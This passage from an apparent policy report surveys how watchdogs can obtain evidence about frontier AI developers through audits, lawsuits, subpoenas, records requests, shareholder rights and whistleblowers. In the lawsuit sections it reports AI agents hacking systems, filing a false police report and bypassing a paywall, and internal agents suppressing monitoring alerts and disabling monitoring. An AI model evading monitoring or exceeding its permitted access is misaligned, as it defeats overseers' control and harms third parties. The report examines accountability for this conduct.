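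For now, Article 40 is of limited use for studying frontier AI. It applies only to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the Commission has designated. At the end of 2025, the Commission had not designated any standalone chatbot. OpenAI had reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature, and the Commission was considering whether to designate it.

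Some chatbots operate inside services that are already covered. Grok operates inside X, for example, so a researcher could plausibly ask for data on how its images spread there. But the research has to concern risks that the service creates in the EU, such as illegal content or harm to children. An application to see a developer's pre-release tests of a model would probably fail.

The table compares the existing arrangements.

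| Arrangement | Who chooses the outsider | Who pays | Safeguards for independence | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit, from 2028 | Developer | Developer | No financial interests; fee can't depend on the result | Summary and redacted report |
| Evaluation by the European Commission's experts | Commission | Commission | Checks on ownership, staff and contracts; developer can object but not veto | No right to the evidence |
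| External evaluation under the EU Code | Developer | Usually the developer or the evaluator's donors | AI Office still developing requirements in June 2026 | Sometimes a summary |
| Research under Article 40 | National regulator | Researcher's own funders | No commercial interests; funding disclosed | Free publication of the results |

Lawmakers have some reason not to give every outsider a right of access. Competitors and foreign intelligence services would apply, and a developer could spend a lot of time answering requests that produce nothing useful. Article 40 shows that a regulator can screen applicants without giving the company the final say. But leaked model weights would do far more damage than most leaked platform data, so a similar scheme for AI developers would need stricter security.

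### Proposals in Massachusetts and Congress

Several proposals would bring evaluators in more often or on stronger terms. None of them appears to have become law by early December 2026.

A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would require large developers to hire independent evaluators every four months to assess the catastrophic risks of their models, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. Under the Illinois law, a company could pass an audit by following a weak framework, whereas Massachusetts evaluators would have to judge how dangerous the models are. Three assessments a year would also fit better with how often developers release models. But developers would still hire their own evaluators, and a firm with repeat business every four months might be even more reluctant to lose the client.

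Two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, as Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards, so evaluators could report what a model can do but would find it harder to say that a developer had fallen short.

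The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. The evaluators would not depend on a developer's fees, and the developer could not decline to have them back, as it can with METR. The proposal was still a discussion draft with one Republican backer, and most of its measures would not start for 18 months. Any federal bill that hasn't passed before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

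Anthropic had also been privately circulating a bill, which Politico published in October. The bill would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). That would make it easier for new groups to enter a field that badly needs them, but would remove one way to keep out evaluators who are incompetent or too close to a developer. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, so an evaluator's warning would rarely be enough to stop a release.

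Safety advocates thought Anthropic's leaked bill was weaker than the main one already before Congress. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described Anthropic as on the defensive. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten. Depending on the new wording, the bill could block Illinois's audits before the first one takes place.

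These proposals differ in how evaluators would be chosen and paid. Massachusetts would have the developer choose and pay the evaluators, as Illinois does. The SAFE AI Act would use evaluators who answer to the government, which gives them the best protection against pressure from the company. It may not protect them from pressure by politicians, which is an important concern given recent events at the main US testing body.

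### Why government testers can't replace a watchdog

Unlike private evaluators, the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), have public funding and can draw on classified knowledge. They can use that knowledge, for example, to judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear weapon would work.

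But both have needed developers' consent to test models before release, so an institute that wants to see the next model has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Many of the detailed results go only to the developer and officials. The public often learns about a test from a few paragraphs in the developer's system card.

Secrecy makes sense for results about weapons, and government testers can still publish findings that embarrass a company, as the UK institute did in August with Claude Mythos 5. But the testers' main task is to find out what models can do, so a watchdog would need another source to learn whether a manager ignored a warning.

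The US centre also faces doubts about its independence from the White House. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report by The Information that the Trump administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre.

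A month later, the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026). The centre is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department. It also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' version of the story, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

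None of this shows that the White House has changed a test result. Closer ties could help the centre, because its warnings may sooner reach people who can act on them. But if the centre doesn't publish its research, outsiders can't check whether politics has affected it. The FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act would each put a new regulator in the Commerce Department, where CAISI already sits, so the regulator's evaluators could come under the same pressure unless Congress protects them.

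## What can be obtained through courts, records requests and shareholder rights?

Under laws that predate AI regulation, courts can order frontier developers to hand over internal emails, and shareholders can demand to see board minutes. Such powers can reach records that a developer would not show an evaluator, but most can be used only by particular people, such as someone the company has harmed, a state official or an investor. A watchdog usually has to become one of these people or persuade one to act.

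### Getting documents through a lawsuit

A watchdog can use discovery only in a lawsuit, and it can sue only if it has standing, a legally recognised stake in the dispute. In a US federal court, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant caused it a concrete injury that the court can remedy. Disapproving of how a company tests its models isn't enough. California's Unfair Competition Law lets private groups sue only if a practice made them lose money or property. But in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an advocacy group can qualify by spending staff time to counter a practice that threatens its mission, as long as the work wasn't just preparation for a lawsuit.

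The plaintiff must also state a valid claim. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, a federal judge dismissed xAI's trade-secret suit because xAI's rewritten complaint still didn't plausibly allege that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used secrets from former xAI employees. Plaintiffs therefore need some evidence before they can compel more, which makes published incident reports valuable to them. California's state courts are a little easier, since a plaintiff there can usually request documents ten days after serving the lawsuit, without waiting for a ruling on whether the claim is valid, though a judge can postpone this.

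Each side in a lawsuit can demand documents and written answers, question witnesses under oath in depositions, and subpoena people and groups outside the case. Federal rules limit requests to material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the stakes. Companies can withhold confidential legal advice, which could include some of the most revealing discussions about whether a release complied with a safety law.

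The documents a plaintiff obtains usually stay secret at first. Judges routinely approve protective orders, which let each side mark documents as confidential and forbid the other side to use them outside the case. Often only outside lawyers may see the most sensitive ones. A nonprofit that finds proof of a skipped safety test in a confidential document therefore can't freely share it with a journalist.

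A document can become public if someone attaches it to a court filing, but normally stays secret otherwise. Anyone who wants the filed document sealed has to justify the secrecy. In the federal courts that cover California, they need "compelling reasons" when the filing concerns the merits of the case. Protecting a trade secret can qualify, but avoiding embarrassment doesn't. A newspaper or watchdog that isn't a party to the case can ask the judge to unseal a filing, which costs far less than suing.

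### What Musk v. OpenAI revealed

The best example so far is Elon Musk's 2024 lawsuit accusing OpenAI and its leaders of betraying its nonprofit mission. Few of OpenAI's other critics could claim a stake comparable to Musk's. He co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its first years, according to the Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Entries from the private journal of OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, entered the court record in Elon Musk's lawsuit under seal in October 2025, became public in January 2026, and were used as evidence at the trial that spring, according to Index.vn's *OpenAI president's private journal entries read aloud in Elon Musk lawsuit*. They cover about a decade of internal debate, including Brockman's thoughts about turning OpenAI into a for-profit company and about personal wealth.

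TechYes' *Highlights musk v altman openai* (2026) reports that the court unsealed thousands of pages that January, including the journal. The pages also included parts of depositions by Altman, Brockman, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, and two of the board members who had voted to fire Altman in 2023.

Some of the evidence concerned safety decisions. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. Futurism's *Under Oath* reports that this was wrong, and that Murati answered "no" when a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth. NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny* reports that Rosie Campbell, a former safety researcher, said Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment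 Safety Board had evaluated it.

Nobody could have learned these things by testing the models. Murati heard Altman's statement herself and risked a perjury charge if she lied, so her testimony is stronger evidence than an anonymous leak. But she now runs a competing AI company, and she can only give her judgement of whether Altman lied or made a mistake. Witnesses can also have ties to the company they testify about. A reader of the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* noticed that Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, didn't know who was paying his lawyers and assumed it was OpenAI.

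Cross-examination let OpenAI add context. Its lawyers got Campbell to agree that, in her "speculative opinion", OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's company, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. An outside evaluator who interviews a former employee in private may never hear how that person would answer the company's best questions.

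The case also shows how slow discovery is. The launch in India was one of the warning signs that led the board to fire Altman in November 2023, so the public heard sworn testimony about it at least two and a half years later. By then OpenAI had replaced the model several times. Evidence this old can show how a company's leaders behave, but it's a poor guide to the safeguards on its current models.

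Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI was about charity law, which limited what anyone could ask. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers warned the lawyers not to turn it into a debate about AI safety, according to The Business Standard's *AI safety concerns overshadow Musk-OpenAI courtroom battle*. Safety came up anyway, partly because the witnesses' honesty and the reasons for firing Altman mattered to the case. A watchdog would have a better chance of getting a developer's safety records by bringing a claim that depends on them.

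Musk lost his case against OpenAI on May 18, 2026. After about two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge adopted its verdict. OpenAI had argued for time limits of three years on the claim that it broke a charitable trust and two years on the claim that its leaders enriched themselves unjustly, according to The Free Press Journal's *The judge jury never actually ruled on the merits*. The jury did not decide whether either claim was true, but the documents from the case remain public. Musk announced an appeal, but the judge suggested that it would be difficult because the timing was a question of fact, DW reported.

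### Two lawsuits over safety

In November 2026, two lawsuits in San Francisco Superior Court raised the issue of safety directly. Four nonprofits, including Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, filed the first on November 12 against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They want the court to block the companies from developing more advanced models.

The nonprofits rely on the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they object to:

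- building AI that can improve itself;
- trying to create AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
- putting advanced models into use when they could cause a catastrophe;
- putting models into use that break into other people's computers;
- putting models into use that their developers may be unable to control.

They also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with rights that everyone shares.

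Besides the attack on Hugging Face, the opening of Irreplaceable Education Fund's complaint alleges that AI agents tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, got into an Australian government healthcare database, sent a false report to Philadelphia police, and bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. It then quotes executives' warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

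The complaint's first 15 footnotes all cite public material, mostly news stories. Such material may be enough to start a lawsuit. The executives' statements are good evidence that the companies knew about the risks, but much weaker evidence that building advanced AI breaks the law. The claim about hacking seems easier to support because laws already forbid hacking, although the companies could argue that they didn't intend it. The nonprofits may also have to show that they lost money or property.

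How much the nonprofits learn will depend on which claims the judge allows. If all five go forward, the nonprofits could seek records from most of the companies' safety work. If the case is limited to hacking, they would probably get logs and emails about particular incidents.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, filed the second lawsuit on November 16, against OpenAI alone. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict safeguards while knowingly developing dangerous models without them, and that its conduct is a public nuisance. He wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state is also seeking civil penalties, and unlike the nonprofits, it doesn't have to show that it lost money.

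Much of the evidence in California Attorney General Bonta's complaint comes from what OpenAI chose to publish. OpenAI reported in October that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR's investigation had also made the basic facts of the Hugging Face attack public. The main exception in the complaint's opening pages is the allegation that OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to Bonta's office. The complaint makes its allegations "on information and belief", a standard phrase for things a plaintiff believes but has not yet proved.

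OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit seemed to single out the company over a problem that every major lab had identified. In OpenAI's defense, he pointed to the detailed technical and independent reports it had published since the attack. Similar disclosures by OpenAI gave the state much of its case. A developer's lawyers could therefore reasonably advise it to publish less next time, which would hurt watchdogs that rely on those reports. But publishing less is also risky, since Bonta accuses OpenAI of a lack of transparency as well.

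Neither lawsuit appears to have produced a ruling by early December. According to Bot Mutiny, none of the companies had filed a response to the nonprofits by November 13. Bot Mutiny also describes a third lawsuit, reported by CBS News, which alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business illegally agreed to slow down AI development. Discovery in that case could expose the companies' private talks about safety limits, and could make them less willing to hold such talks.

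### What attorneys general can demand

An attorney general can usually demand records before suing. California Attorney General Bonta announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August and served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI on September 29, according to the state Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued seven weeks later.

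A subpoena may not produce quick answers, because a company can object that the demand is too broad, and the state then has to ask a judge to enforce it. Bonta alleges that OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office. The lawsuit also allows the state to use ordinary discovery, with a judge already in place to settle such disputes.

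Other officials are using similar powers. The Law360 headline *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks* indicates that California was not the first. According to Bot Mutiny, Axios reported that the Federal Trade Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands in October for documents about safety incidents. Florida sued OpenAI in June over ChatGPT's safety and asked a judge in September to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. At least eight states had also sued by mid-November over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users.

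A watchdog can send these officials evidence and suggest what to ask for, but it can't make them act. It also may not see the results, because California's public records law generally exempts investigation files. The public then learns only what the state puts in a complaint, a settlement or a press release.

Attorneys general also supervise charities, which gives them unusual power over OpenAI because it began as one. In April 2025 a coalition of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to investigate OpenAI and halt a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control over its main business. The *Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) argued that OpenAI's assets still had to serve its charitable purpose, and asked Bonta to transfer the charity's assets to an independent nonprofit.

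The petitioners built their case from public sources, including OpenAI's blog posts, its incorporation papers and its application for tax exemption. They didn't need legal standing because they weren't suing. But a petition doesn't entitle anyone to documents, and an attorney general can ignore it.

In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the plan to end the nonprofit's control, saying it had heard from civic leaders and talked to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. That October, the attorneys general let a revised restructuring go ahead with conditions on safety and governance. The petitioners got part of what they wanted, although the assets didn't go to an independent charity. It's hard to know how much they influenced the outcome, because Musk's lawsuit was also putting pressure on OpenAI. Charity law offers much less leverage over Anthropic, Google and Meta, which all began as companies.

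### Asking the government for its records

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, almost anyone can ask a federal agency for records it already has. The law doesn't apply to private companies, but a watchdog can ask for what developers have sent to the government, such as testing agreements or emails about an incident.

The requester describes the records in writing, and the agency normally has 20 working days to decide whether to release them, though agencies often take much longer. A requester can appeal within the agency and then sue in federal court, where the government has to justify what it withholds. Anyone whose request the agency refused can sue, so a watchdog doesn't need to show that an AI company harmed it.

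The exemption most likely to protect developers covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected a test requiring proof of substantial competitive harm. Information now qualifies at least when its owner normally keeps it private and gave it to the government with an assurance of privacy. A developer could argue that the results of a failed safety test are confidential even if they would be useless to competitors. Agencies usually consult the company before releasing such records, and the company can sue to block the release.

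Government testers have mostly relied on developers' consent, and without this protection a company might refuse to share an unreleased model because its rivals could request the test results. But the protection can also hide a failure from the public.

Protect Democracy, a US nonprofit, sued under the Act for records about the federal government's voluntary framework for testing AI, and reached an agreement with the Trump administration in September. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined by letter to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The exemption for trade secrets doesn't obviously cover a framework written by officials, though parts of it could contain companies' information. Another exemption protects officials' internal deliberations, and agencies often use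 it to withhold drafts. Protect Democracy can still ask the court to review the refusal, but winning could take months or years.

### What shareholders can see

Companies that sell shares to the public have to tell investors about important risks. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026. In an amended registration statement filed on November 10, it warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. The nonprofits quoted the warning in their lawsuit two days later.

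Such warnings are useful because investors can sue over materially false statements in a registration statement. But companies also include warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so they tend to list every serious risk they can think of. Anthropic's warning shows that it considered the risk worth disclosing, but it doesn't show how likely its staff think a catastrophe is.

As a listed company, Anthropic must also file quarterly and annual reports. Under a rule adopted in 2023, listed companies must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The rule could leave out much of what a watchdog cares about. It covers threats to the company's own systems and information, so it might not apply if Anthropic's agents broke into someone else's. An incident that alarms safety researchers may also be too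 small to matter financially to a company of Anthropic's size.

Investors who sue for fraud face another delay, because a 1995 law pauses discovery in most federal securities cases while the judge decides whether to dismiss the claim. Congress wanted to keep weak lawsuits from forcing companies into expensive settlements, but the pause means investors must make a detailed case before they see internal records.

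Shareholders in Delaware companies have a separate right to inspect certain records under section 220 of the state's corporation law. They need a proper purpose related to their investment. Investigating wrongdoing qualifies if they can show a credible basis for suspecting it. After two fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, shareholders used this right to get more than 600,000 pages of records. They cited the records to argue that Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety, and in 2021 a judge allowed much of their lawsuit to proceed.

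Delaware narrowed shareholders' right to inspect company records in March 2025, after companies complained that inspections were turning into full discovery before anyone had filed a lawsuit. Shareholders can now normally inspect only a defined set of formal records, such as board minutes, material given to directors and recent annual financial statements. To get anything else, such as emails, they generally need to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential.

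The Boeing shareholders might still have found their most important evidence under the new rules, because board minutes can show that directors rarely discussed safety. An Anthropic shareholder could try to find out what directors knew about the incidents in which the company's models reached the open internet. An email in which a manager agreed to skip a safety test would be much harder to get. A company can also require confidentiality, so a watchdog that buys one share can't expect to publish whatever it finds.

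Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty, and at a listed company they normally need to own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million of them, whichever is worth less. Members of the public cannot sue to enforce it, even if the company's models harm them.

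### Cost, secret settlements and subpoenas to critics

Litigation against a frontier developer can be very expensive. Musk's companies are also suing OpenAI in Texas, alleging that it conspired with Apple to monopolise the market for AI chatbots. They sued in 2025, and the jury trial is due in March 2027. OpenAI has hired two of New York's leading law firms for the case, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋* (2026), and Musk's companies have lawyers from three firms. Few watchdogs could afford a case like this. Cases under the Unfair Competition Law are harder to fund because private plaintiffs can't win damages to pay their lawyers, though a court can order the losing company to pay their fees.

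A settlement can also end a case before the evidence comes out. Apple settled with Musk's companies in September 2026 on undisclosed terms. AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026) reports that the judge refused a request from OpenAI, Apple's co-defendant, to see the terms. The public has even less chance of seeing such terms. A nonprofit that sues mainly to expose documents could refuse a secret settlement, but it would then have to keep paying for the case and might lose.

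Developers can use discovery too. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed some of its critics in its defence against Musk. In October, NBC News reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas, including Encode, the Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation, which published the petition to Bonta. OpenAI asked about their funding and contacts with Musk. Nathan Calvin of Encode said the company also demanded his private messages about SB 53, then a bill that Encode supported.

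OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk and that OpenAI wanted to know who was behind the groups opposing its restructuring. He called the subpoenas a normal part of litigation. Encode and the Midas Project denied that Musk funded them. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the company's conduct "doesn't seem great".

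OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk, since he ran a competitor and evidence that he secretly backed the groups could have helped its defence. Why OpenAI needed Encode's messages about a state bill is less clear. Even a legitimate subpoena can be a serious burden for a group with a few employees. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, said insurers refused to cover the organisation because of the dispute.

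A watchdog that brings its own lawsuit exposes itself to much broader demands. The developer can ask for internal emails, donation records and perhaps the identities of confidential sources, although a judge may limit those requests.

| Route | Who can use it | What it yields | Time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery in a civil lawsuit | Someone with standing and a valid claim | Internal documents and sworn testimony, often secret at first | Often more than a year before much becomes public | Cost, and getting past early attempts to dismiss the case |
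| Motion to unseal court records | Anyone, including the press | Documents already filed in someone else's case | Weeks to months | Trade secrets; unfiled documents stay private |
| Attorney general's subpoena | State officials; watchdogs can only urge them to act | Internal records, mostly for officials | Weeks to months, longer if the company resists | Political will and company objections |
| Charity-law petition | Anyone can ask; the attorney general decides | Possible conditions on a charity, but no right to documents | Months, with no deadline | Useful mainly against OpenAI |
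| Freedom-of-information request | Almost anyone | Records that a federal agency holds | 20 working days in principle; sometimes years | Exemptions for trade secrets and internal deliberations |
| Securities filings | Anyone can read them | Risks and events important to investors | Quarterly and yearly, with faster reports of some events | Safety problems may not be financially important |
| Delaware inspection | Shareholders with a proper purpose | Mostly board minutes and other formal records | Weeks if the company agrees; months in court | The 2025 limits and confidentiality terms |

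## How does evidence reach outsiders from employees?

Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. *The New York Times* reported this exchange, and twenty House Democrats cited it in an October 29 letter to OpenAI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). The lawmakers complained that OpenAI hadn't mentioned the warnings when it answered earlier questions from Congress in August.

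Often only the employees involved can tell outsiders about a spoken warning, which may leave no document for a court to demand, or a skipped test, which leaves no result for an auditor to read. They can also tell an investigator which records to ask for.

### What keeps employees quiet

Frontier developers' employees sign confidentiality agreements. Some have also had to promise never to criticise the company. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, although refusing put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. After press coverage, OpenAI told former employees that it wouldn't enforce such terms and removed them from its exit papers, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

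In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They complained that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked companies to drop non-disparagement terms, set up an anonymous way to reach the board and regulators, and not punish people who went public after other routes had failed. They accepted that companies could still protect their trade secrets.

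OpenAI published its internal policy on raising concerns later that year, and California has since banned contracts that stop some reports to officials. But employees still have a lot to lose. The paper *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported data that put the median pay of Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, about half of it in equity. Employees earn their equity over several years, and courts haven't settled whether someone fired for whistleblowing can recover the part they hadn't yet earned. A foreign employee who is fired may also lose the right to stay in the country.

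Outsiders can rarely tell why a company fired someone. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove the dismissal was retaliation, and that this difficulty alone may discourage others from speaking up.

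### Reporting to the company or to California

SB 53 gives its broadest protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Under the text published by FindLaw, a covered employee can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public.

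Lawmakers narrowed this clause shortly before passing it. The San Francisco Public Press reported that early drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. The California State Assembly committee's analysis lists removing contractors among the changes made to address opponents' concerns. Developers often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour, so the change excluded some of the people most likely to notice a problem. The clause also leaves out evaluators such as METR's staff.

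It is unclear how many employees count as covered. According to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, most people whose work relates to AI safety probably do, but a court might limit the term to a small team. California's general whistleblower law protects any employee, covered or not, who reports a violation of law, including SB 53, to a government agency or a manager. An engineer who knows that the company skipped a test its framework required is therefore better protected than one who thinks the test was too weak. To be protected, the second engineer would have to be a covered employee and reasonably believe that the weakness could lead to a catastrophe on the scale SB 53 defines. The lower threshold in Assembly Bill 1 should widen this protection too.

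Under California's SB 53, an employee who sues over retaliation must show that their report contributed to it. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A judge can block a dismissal while the case continues, and an employee who wins can recover legal fees. The law's whistleblower clause doesn't mention damages, but LawAI expects them to be available. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts expensive litigation over what an employee can claim. The state can fine the company only $10,000 per violation.

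Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally. The company has to send the employee monthly updates and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in them. Employees can use this channel if they act in good faith, but they are protected from retaliation only if they have reasonable cause for their concern. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported concern could therefore use the channel correctly and have no claim under the retaliation clause if the company identified and fired them. The law doesn't expressly forbid the company from trying to find out who made a report.

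Internal reports can get a problem fixed quickly and make it harder for directors to say they never knew, but outsiders don't see them. Employees' reports to the Attorney General are as confidential as developers' incident reports, and the public will get only anonymised yearly summaries. LawAI says these state channels don't guarantee confidentiality, although the Assembly analysis describes an existing rule requiring officials to protect a hotline caller's identity during the initial review.

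Other states protect more people. LawAI notes that New York's general whistleblower law covers contractors and reports of a serious danger to even one person. Illinois's general law has covered substantial and specific dangers to public safety since 2025. These laws are less helpful to most employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta because all four companies have their headquarters in California.

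### Federal agencies and Congress

No general federal law protects private-sector employees who report a danger that isn't illegal. Securities law helps if the company has also misled investors. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud to a manager, a federal agency or Congress. Employees fired for such a report can get their jobs back with lost pay. Google's and Meta's employees already had this protection, and Anthropic's gained it when the company listed its shares.

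The Dodd-Frank Act offers double back pay to people who suffer retaliation for reporting to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The SEC can also give people who report to it a share of a large penalty. SEC Rule 21F-17 bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop someone from contacting the agency.

Suppose Anthropic falsely told investors that it monitored all its internal AI agents. An employee who knew the statement was false and reported it to the SEC would probably be protected. If Anthropic had described its monitoring honestly, an employee who thought the monitoring was inadequate would probably have no case under securities law.

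Outside evaluators might also get some whistleblower protection. In *Lawson v. FMR LLC* (2014), the Supreme Court held that Sarbanes-Oxley's whistleblower protection covers employees of a listed company's contractors. That could help Faculty's staff at Anthropic, though how far the ruling extends is uncertain. METR's staff may have a weaker claim because Anthropic doesn't pay METR.

Congress can make evidence public much faster than a state agency, but SB 53 may not protect an employee who takes evidence there. LawAI doubts that the law's undefined term "federal authority" includes members of Congress. Some people have instead left their companies before speaking out. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and posted a resignation letter that drew more than 100 million views within days. The letter helped unite three senators behind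 one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026).

The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that Coxon would testify to the City Council, whose speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. Coxon mainly warned that AI could become too powerful for people to control. A watchdog needs more specific testimony to show that a company broke a promise, though a researcher's fears about the future may still deserve attention.

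### Reporting to the EU's AI Office

The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. Employees, contractors, shareholders and managers can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). They can submit documents and answer officials' questions through a secure inbox without giving their names (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). The Commission's separate complaints tool isn't anonymous, so a watchdog without a professional connection to the company would have to identify itself.

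Users of the European Commission's AI Act whistleblower tool had no legal protection against retaliation by their employer until August 2, 2026, when the EU's Whistleblower Directive began to cover reports of AI Act breaches. The Commission had announced this change in a statement quoted in Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*. The directive protects employees, contractors and whistleblowers' relatives, and makes an employer show that any punishment had a cause other than the report. It can also protect people who go to the press, for example if officials failed to act on their report or the public is in imminent danger.

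These rules work best for people employed in the EU, such as staff in Dublin. An engineer in San Francisco can send a report to the AI Office, but if fired for it, would probably struggle to use European law to get their job back. Google DeepMind's employees in London are outside the directive too, but a UK law from 1998 protects workers who report dangers to health and safety.

### Lawyers, support groups and journalists

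A lawyer is usually the safest first contact because the conversation is confidential. Federal trade-secret law also gives immunity to an employee who tells a secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report a suspected violation of law.

Several nonprofits help employees find advice. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which co-published the analysis by Gitau and colleagues, connects employees with lawyers who often work for free and offers employees grants for their defence. Its Third Opinion service lets them anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential information. For example, an engineer could ask whether a strange test result is a concern before risking their job by reporting it.

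Another nonprofit, Psst.org, stores employees' information securely and looks for other employees with similar concerns, so no one has to come forward alone. It joined the Government Accountability Project, the Signals Network and other groups in supporting a federal whistleblower bill, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

Employees take a greater legal risk when they talk to a watchdog or journalist. SB 53 doesn't explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent. California forbids employers to punish people for discussing working conditions, but FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code* shows that this rule doesn't permit employees to reveal trade secrets. Non-disparagement terms in the state must also allow employees to discuss unlawful acts in the workplace, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities* (2024).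 An employee can rely on these rules to describe harassment or an illegal order, but much less to publish safety test results.

### The federal whistleblower bill

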